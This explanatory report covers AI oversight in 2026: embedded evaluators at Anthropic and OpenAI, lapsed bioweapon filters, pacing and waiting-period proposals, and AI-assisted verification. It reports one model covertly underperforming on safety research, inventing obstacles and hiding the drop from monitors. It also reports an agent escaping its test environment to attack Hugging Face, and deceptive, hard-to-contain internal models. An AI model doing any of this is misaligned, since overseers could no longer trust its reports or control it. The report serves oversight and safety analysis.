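In September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic, similar to what an employee has. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

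Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six-person team desks, equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, though both have less access than METR.

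The terms are better than they used to be. Five days after the announcement, METR published a review it had begun under older terms, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, but it didn't do so or redact anything. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that under the new arrangement Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions, though it can still require METR to remove certain sensitive information.

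These redactions can be extensive, as they were in METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. This prevents the company from secretly deleting an unfavourable result, but METR wrote that readers still had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic has a reasonable argument for some secrecy. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. If AI research is already moving too fast for safety, publishing them could make the problem worse. A regulator or a second evaluator could check the evidence in private without creating this risk.

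Anthropic also controls what evaluators investigate. Midway through the assessment, it dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities, according to Bot Mutiny. METR had not reached a conclusion on this by then. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR's oversight of Anthropic is nothing like bank supervision, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant with such close ties to a client would normally have to step aside.

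METR's reviews suggest it is willing to criticise Anthropic. It found the February evidence inadequate and thought the company might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had publicly said it had not reached. But Gyges's point about authority is much harder to answer, because METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank can't turn away its examiners because it dislikes their questions.

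OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to give evaluators the same kind of access. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which has a defined task. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

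The agreement with Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, is the more ambitious of the two with published details. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo Research staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, whether training encourages this, and whether a monitor reading a model's reasoning would notice. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn what the team couldn't examine.

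Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems, has only six weeks to check how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score without really doing the task. The assignment is narrow but valuable, because OpenAI relies on such tests when deciding whether to release a model.

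These arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as apparently much more restrictive than "employee level" access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but makes the same criticism. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a claim Mowshowitz considers plausible, but OpenAI does not mention Altman's stronger promise.

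The difference matters because an employee can come across a problem that nobody asked about. An assessor with six weeks to review one set of tests probably won't notice that a safeguard has failed in another part of the company. But more access alone wouldn't be enough. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes. Another team can't repeat a test if it can't see the model or the data.

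### Where safeguards fail

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, and during that time the model could escape its restrictions or tamper with its successor's training.

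Apollo Research adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. Anthropic gave an example in its August risk report. The company runs classifiers, programs meant to block a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on conversations with contractors for 11 months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The 133 million conversations average about 400,000 a day.

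Anthropic disclosed the gap voluntarily, and the gap does not mean that any contractor sought help with a weapon. But even a perfect test of the model or the classifiers would have missed it, because the classifiers could work perfectly wherever Anthropic had switched them on. Someone had to check whether they covered every route to the model. That is ordinary auditing, and it requires much less knowledge of AI than estimating how fast research is accelerating.

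Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found vulnerabilities in the version running in July. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

| Kind of check | What it can reveal | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmarks | How released models compare on well-defined tasks | Unreleased models and work that is hard to score |
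| Outside tests just before release | Dangerous abilities in the finished model | Incidents during training and internal use |
| A company's own monitoring | What its agents do from day to day | Any system the monitoring doesn't cover |
| Embedded assessors | Internal evidence, procedures and unreleased models | Anything outside their agreed task |

### Holding back a model

Safeguards have sometimes stopped a product. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards for alignment, or how reliably a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised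 tasks.

This is good evidence that test results can lead a company to delay a release, even under heavy competition. The delay was short, though, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI also based the decision on its own evidence. If it had released GPT-6.1 Astra anyway, outsiders might never have learned how badly the model had done in testing.

In August, Anthropic also disclosed an internal system called Model 2, apparently more powerful than Mythos, which it did not plan to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was not slowing development more broadly. It had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

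By late November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026). Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Employees' fears are weaker evidence than published test results would be, but outsiders don't have those results.

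Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. This would protect the public from misuse, but it would not slow the feedback loop in AI research, which depends on internal use. It would also leave public benchmarks further behind, because most independent researchers could not test the best models. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The agent that attacked Hugging Face escaped from OpenAI's testing environment, so withholding it from sale would not have prevented the attack.

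## What could close the gap?

The gap between AI progress and institutions can narrow if AI companies slow down or if the people who oversee them speed up. Overseers can speed up by making rules differently or by using AI to do more of the checking.

### Slowing development

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued for slower progress so that risk prevention could keep up (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). In November, he proposed principles for a law and announced that Anthropic had begun to act on them (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

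The company delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files a thief would need to copy it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

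By contrast, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

The two numbers differ so much because Anthropic postponed one training run but kept doing research. Its staff still have their existing models and can run experiments, and the postponed run will start with any better methods they find in the meantime. Anthropic therefore loses only the extra help that the new model would have given its researchers. If that help would have made progress 6 per cent faster, going without it for six weeks would set Anthropic back about two and a half days. At 30 per cent, the setback would be nearly 13 days. Halting all research for six weeks would set Anthropic back about six weeks.

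The delay is worth more than two or three days, however, because it also gives Anthropic six weeks to secure a model before it exists. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real, since a company that had just finished pretraining might spend the next six weeks on post-training anyway. Outsiders can't easily answer this without knowing how Anthropic uses its chips.

Anthropic's other measure is a waiting period. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on improving the capabilities of future ones. Amodei proposes a law requiring a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, for every leading company. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much a wait would delay superintelligence. Lifland's estimates cover two earlier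 milestones.

| Wait before each new model does capabilities research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

A 14-day wait achieves more than a six-week training delay because it applies to every new model and weakens the most important link in the feedback loop. The effect is still modest because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

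These figures all come from one group's model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Lifland also generously assumed that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. A company that had to wait only after major new models could make many small updates instead.

Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals wouldn't provide that much time. If each day of waiting continued to add about two days of delay, a one-year delay would require waiting nearly six months for every model. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). He supposes that AI will become extremely capable after six more generations of Claude. Waiting 14 days for each would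 total 84 days, and the actual delay would be shorter if research continued during the waits.

### Pauses, compute limits and the race with China

Lifland would go much further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible. He would use the pause to show China that the US was serious and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and kept racing, he would have the US resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead. He thinks making superintelligence safe needs many years, more time than any single country's lead can provide.

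Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he thinks it can be built safely. He estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If only American companies adopted a 60-day wait, the resulting four-month delay could use up a third to two-thirds of that lead.

There are good replies to this objection, at least for short delays, but they would not support an American pause lasting several years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei himself thinks the US has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, such as tighter chip controls. China's progress also depends partly on American progress. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, reports that Chinese laboratories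 have used tens of thousands of fake accounts to copy American models. They would have less to copy if American companies slowed down, and better security would make the models harder to steal.

A long pause would therefore need other countries to join, and each would want proof that the others had stopped. Proof is difficult because the same chips can serve customers or run experiments. An inspector could count the chips in a known data centre and still not know what they were being used for. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies said in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to slow progress deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) describes the groundwork as finding ways to measure AI progress, how far AI research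 has been automated, and how companies divide their compute. Outsiders don't yet know how even Anthropic, the company they know best, divides its compute between safety and capabilities, because it dropped a check that METR had planned.

Lifland also favours limits on the compute that companies use for research and development. A regulator could enforce such a limit without deciding how dangerous each model is. It could also work well if Tadepalli is right that faster researchers achieve much less without more chips.

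The effect of a legal limit on experimental compute would depend on how easily AI labour can replace experiments. Suppose AI quadruples a company's research labour while the limit keeps its experimental compute fixed. If labour and compute have equal weights, research would go 1.6 times as fast with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, twice as fast with an elasticity of 1, and 2.3 times as fast with an elasticity of 2.58, the higher of Whitfill and Wu's estimates. In all three cases, research would speed up by much less than the fourfold increase in labour. But if AI multiplied labour by 100, research would go about 2, 10 and 35 times as fast, respectively. A limit that works today could therefore become very weak once AI can do most of the research. Better algorithms would also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips.

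American companies face a legal problem if they try to slow down together. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing development was an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

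A law that imposed the same wait on every company would largely avoid the problem, since companies would be obeying the law rather than making an agreement with competitors. Companies also wouldn't lose ground to domestic rivals by being careful. But passing such a law takes time, so even a deliberate slowdown depends partly on faster institutions.

### Rules that take effect at a set level of capability

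Lawmakers can save time by voting on a response before anyone needs it. Under a trigger-based rule, a developer must have certain safeguards once its model can do a certain thing. Anthropic's safety framework already pairs thresholds with safeguards that the company recommends for the whole industry, and a law could make those safeguards compulsory.

Kornbluh, who campaigns for stricter regulation, describes a plan by Senator Mark Kelly that would work this way. Technical, defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for AI, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would require its own safeguards, as biosafety levels do for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The agencies would have six months to publish the standards. At the recent pace, time horizons would roughly triple in those six months, but after that a model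 could move up a level without a new vote in Congress.

Someone still has to measure when a model reaches a level. Anthropic's estimate that AI had made its research just under twice as fast shows how hard this can be near a threshold. One solution is to set the trigger early, so that a wrong measurement leads to unnecessary precautions rather than a failure to take necessary ones. Another is to require the developer to prove that its model is below the threshold. Kornbluh supports a similar approach to safety standards, in which independent testers verify the company's evidence, as happens with new drugs.

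An expert agency with standing powers could adjust the rules without waiting for Congress to pass a new law. For example, it could substantially lengthen Amodei's proposed waiting period. Kornbluh suggests the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a model and wants the agency to have its own source of funding. She puts the budget of the government's AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs.

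Agencies can be slow too, and a president who dislikes their work can interfere. As Kornbluh notes, recent Supreme Court decisions let a president dismiss the leaders of most independent agencies for any reason, and judges no longer have to accept an agency's interpretation of the law. She therefore wants Congress to write specific duties and deadlines into law, with default rules that take effect if the agency misses a deadline, as Congress once did for hazardous waste. Specific duties are easier to enforce but go out of date faster, as the American ozone law did. It is probably safest for a statute to set deadlines, rights of access and default rules, and for an agency to keep the technical thresholds current.

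### Early warning from data on AI research

Capability tests show what a model could do to speed up AI research, but not how much a company relies on it. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking both the automation of AI research and what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight that research needs and how much it gets. The table lists some of the main metrics.

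| What to measure | What would be a warning |
|---|---|
| Research tasks done by AI alone, by people, and by both together | AI alone does best, so people add little |
| How researchers spend their time, recorded by software | Less time spent checking AI's work |
| Use of AI in decisions about research priorities, training and deployment | AI has more influence over major decisions |
| Defects in AI-written code and analyses, by level of oversight | More defects get past reviewers |
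| Attempts by AI systems to sabotage experiments or hide misbehaviour | Attempts become more frequent or more serious |
| Division of compute among research activities | A shift towards running AI systems inside the company |
| Compute's share of research spending | Spending shifts from people to chips |
| Actions that AI may take without human approval | Significant actions appear on the list |

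Another metric tests oversight directly. A company tells an AI system to sabotage a copy of the company's research environment, then counts how often its monitoring catches the attempts. This measures whether the monitoring works, but not whether a model would attempt sabotage without being told to.

No single number is enough. For example, compute's share of spending could rise because training runs are getting larger, even if AI does no more of the research. Chan and colleagues would worry more if AI took part in more major decisions while defects in its work also became more common. They suggest reporting the most sensitive figures to government in confidence, and perhaps publishing only industry totals.

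Cunningham and colleagues want data that would show whether acceleration is close to sustaining itself. Their three biggest unknowns are how fast algorithms are improving inside the companies; how research spending is divided among people, data, experiments and AI labour; and how much AI contributes directly, measured, for example, by its share of technical advances. They also ask for figures on the compute used to train models since 2024, and for staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers.

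The division of spending matters because a company that spends efficiently puts more money into the inputs that contribute more. Under that assumption, Cunningham and colleagues derive a simple formula for k, the elasticity of research effort with respect to AI capability:

k = γ × S

S is the share of research spending that goes on AI labour, meaning running AI systems to do research. γ measures the value of more capable AI relative to running more of the same AI, and existing estimates put it between 0.15 and 0.3. The acceleration sustains itself if k is above about 0.15. If γ is 0.3, k reaches that threshold when AI labour takes up about half of research spending. If γ is 0.15, k would only just reach about 0.15 even if AI labour took up the entire budget.

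A rise in this share from 10 to 40 per cent in a year would give a regulator a useful warning, but an imprecise one, because the estimates of γ are old. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share at any company.

Some of the missing information would be cheap to collect. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with double the researchers, double the compute, or both. If managers said that doubling researchers alone would add almost nothing, compute would probably be the bottleneck. Their answers would be opinions, with the usual faults of surveys, but randomised experiments on whole research teams would cost far more.

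### Rules that cover more than the model

A rule that applies only to a model can fail because people keep improving what they build around it. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, call these improvements non-model gains. One kind comes from using more compute on each answer, and a new method of doing this let a model with 4 billion parameters perform about as well as some larger reasoning models. Another comes from tools and from agents working together. A third comes from special assets, such as classified data, that the developer lacked when testing the model.

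A regulator might test a model in January, find that it can't carry out a serious cyberattack, and approve it. In June, somebody might connect ten copies of it to a debugger and a library of known software flaws, and the combined system might succeed, even though the model itself hasn't changed. Building such a system costs far less than training a model, and once somebody publishes the method, others can freely copy it.

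Goemans and colleagues would keep rules for models and add rules for the systems built on them, the companies that provide them, the agents that act for people, and the cloud services that run them. They also suggest testers would do better to ask what a person with given resources could get a model to do in a given time. Rules for companies are especially relevant to the feedback loop, because AI research inside a company depends on its chips, staff and internal agents as much as on any single model.

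### The case against early rules

Faster lawmaking can produce bad laws. According to Kornbluh, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders propose banning recursive self-improvement. But Amodei, quoted by Lifland, points out that AI companies have used models for years to make chips' calculations more efficient and to write code that filters data. A broad ban could outlaw this ordinary work, while a ban on systems that build their successors without any human involvement would not address the acceleration METR has already measured. Lawmakers would have to draw a line somewhere between the two, and there is little evidence about where it should go.

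Early evidence can also mislead lawmakers. In mid-2025, the best available experiment had found that AI made experienced programmers slower. Lawmakers relying on that result would have treated the automation of AI research as a distant concern, while the most alarming staff surveys might have led them to think it was closer than it was. Chan and colleagues warn that rapid progress could push governments into hasty rules that are too broad or impossible to enforce.

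This is a strong argument against detailed bans but a much weaker one against collecting data. If a reporting rule requires the wrong figure, a company wastes some staff time and the government can change the rule the next year. A mistaken ban could stop useful research for years. It therefore makes sense to require companies to report data early, and to use that data to help decide what should trigger burdensome restrictions later.

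### Using AI for oversight

If AI produces more work every month, the people who check it will fall behind unless they check faster. AI can help with the checking, and software security offers some of the best evidence so far. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic described how Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found. Such work used to be so slow that verifying one operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years.

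Proofs are useful because nobody has to trust the system that wrote them. A separate program checks every step and rejects a faulty proof, however convincing it looks to a person. Experts can then concentrate on whether the proof establishes the right thing.

A mathematical proof about software may establish much less than a reader expects. One of Anthropic's proofs shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error, but only if they run a single sequence of instructions at a time and receive inputs up to a set size. Proofs like this could help secure the software that contains an AI agent, which matters because an OpenAI agent has broken out of its testing environment. But nobody knows how to write "this model will not deceive its developers" as a mathematical statement that a program could check.

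AI may also speed up one stage of safety work and create a backlog at the next. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software flaws in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, and the bottleneck moved from finding flaws to fixing them.

Chan and colleagues see other advantages. AI agents leave detailed logs of their work, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would never accept for themselves. Automation could also give researchers more time for oversight, if they don't use it to make models more capable.

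The most worrying evidence against this approach comes from OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026). Staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, described as either safety research or capabilities research. The model completed about 16 per cent of the graded items when the work was described as capabilities research, but about 10 per cent when it was described as safety research. It didn't disclose the drop in performance, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

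The drop was associated with ethical doubts that the model expressed. Some of the tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. The finding therefore doesn't show that the model wanted safety research to fail. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had essentially no gap, so the problem isn't inevitable. But the gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI couldn't find the exact cause. Hidden poor work is worse for a safety team than a refusal, because the team may conclude that a good idea doesn't work.

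A difference like this matters because safety work has to keep up with capabilities work. Suppose new capabilities create ten safety problems a month and a safety team solves ten. If AI makes capabilities research three times as fast but safety research only twice as fast, 30 problems arrive each month and the team solves 20. After a year, 120 are unsolved. To keep up, the team would also need to work three times as fast.

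If safety work is already behind, speeding it up by the same factor as capabilities research won't close the gap. Suppose ten new safety problems arise each month and a team solves eight, so its backlog grows by two a month. If AI triples the speed of both kinds of research, thirty problems arise, the team solves twenty-four, and the backlog grows by six a month. The team would need to work 3.75 times as fast as it originally did to stop the backlog growing, and faster still to reduce it.

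AI may help safety research less than capabilities research. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can grade the result, and Chan and colleagues point out that safety is harder to measure, partly because a model may hide its misbehaviour. They recommend that companies compare AI's performance on safety and capabilities tasks, and ask the teams working on each how much AI helps them. OpenAI's experiment with matched tasks is a good example of such a comparison, and other companies could repeat it with every new model.

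A company can also close the gap by putting more people and chips into safety research. If AI makes safety researchers twice as fast and capabilities researchers three times as fast, a safety team 50% larger could keep pace, assuming its output grows in proportion to its size. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post says that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which would speed up safety work and slow capabilities work.

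Waiting periods could help in the same way. Under Anthropic's rule, capabilities researchers have to keep using the old model for 14 days while safety researchers can use the new one. If a new model arrived every eight weeks and made researchers 20 per cent faster, this would give safety teams an average advantage of about 5 per cent, far too little to make up for a large difference in how much AI helps the two groups. With a 60-day wait, safety researchers would always be at least one model ahead, and their advantage would be 20 per cent or slightly more.
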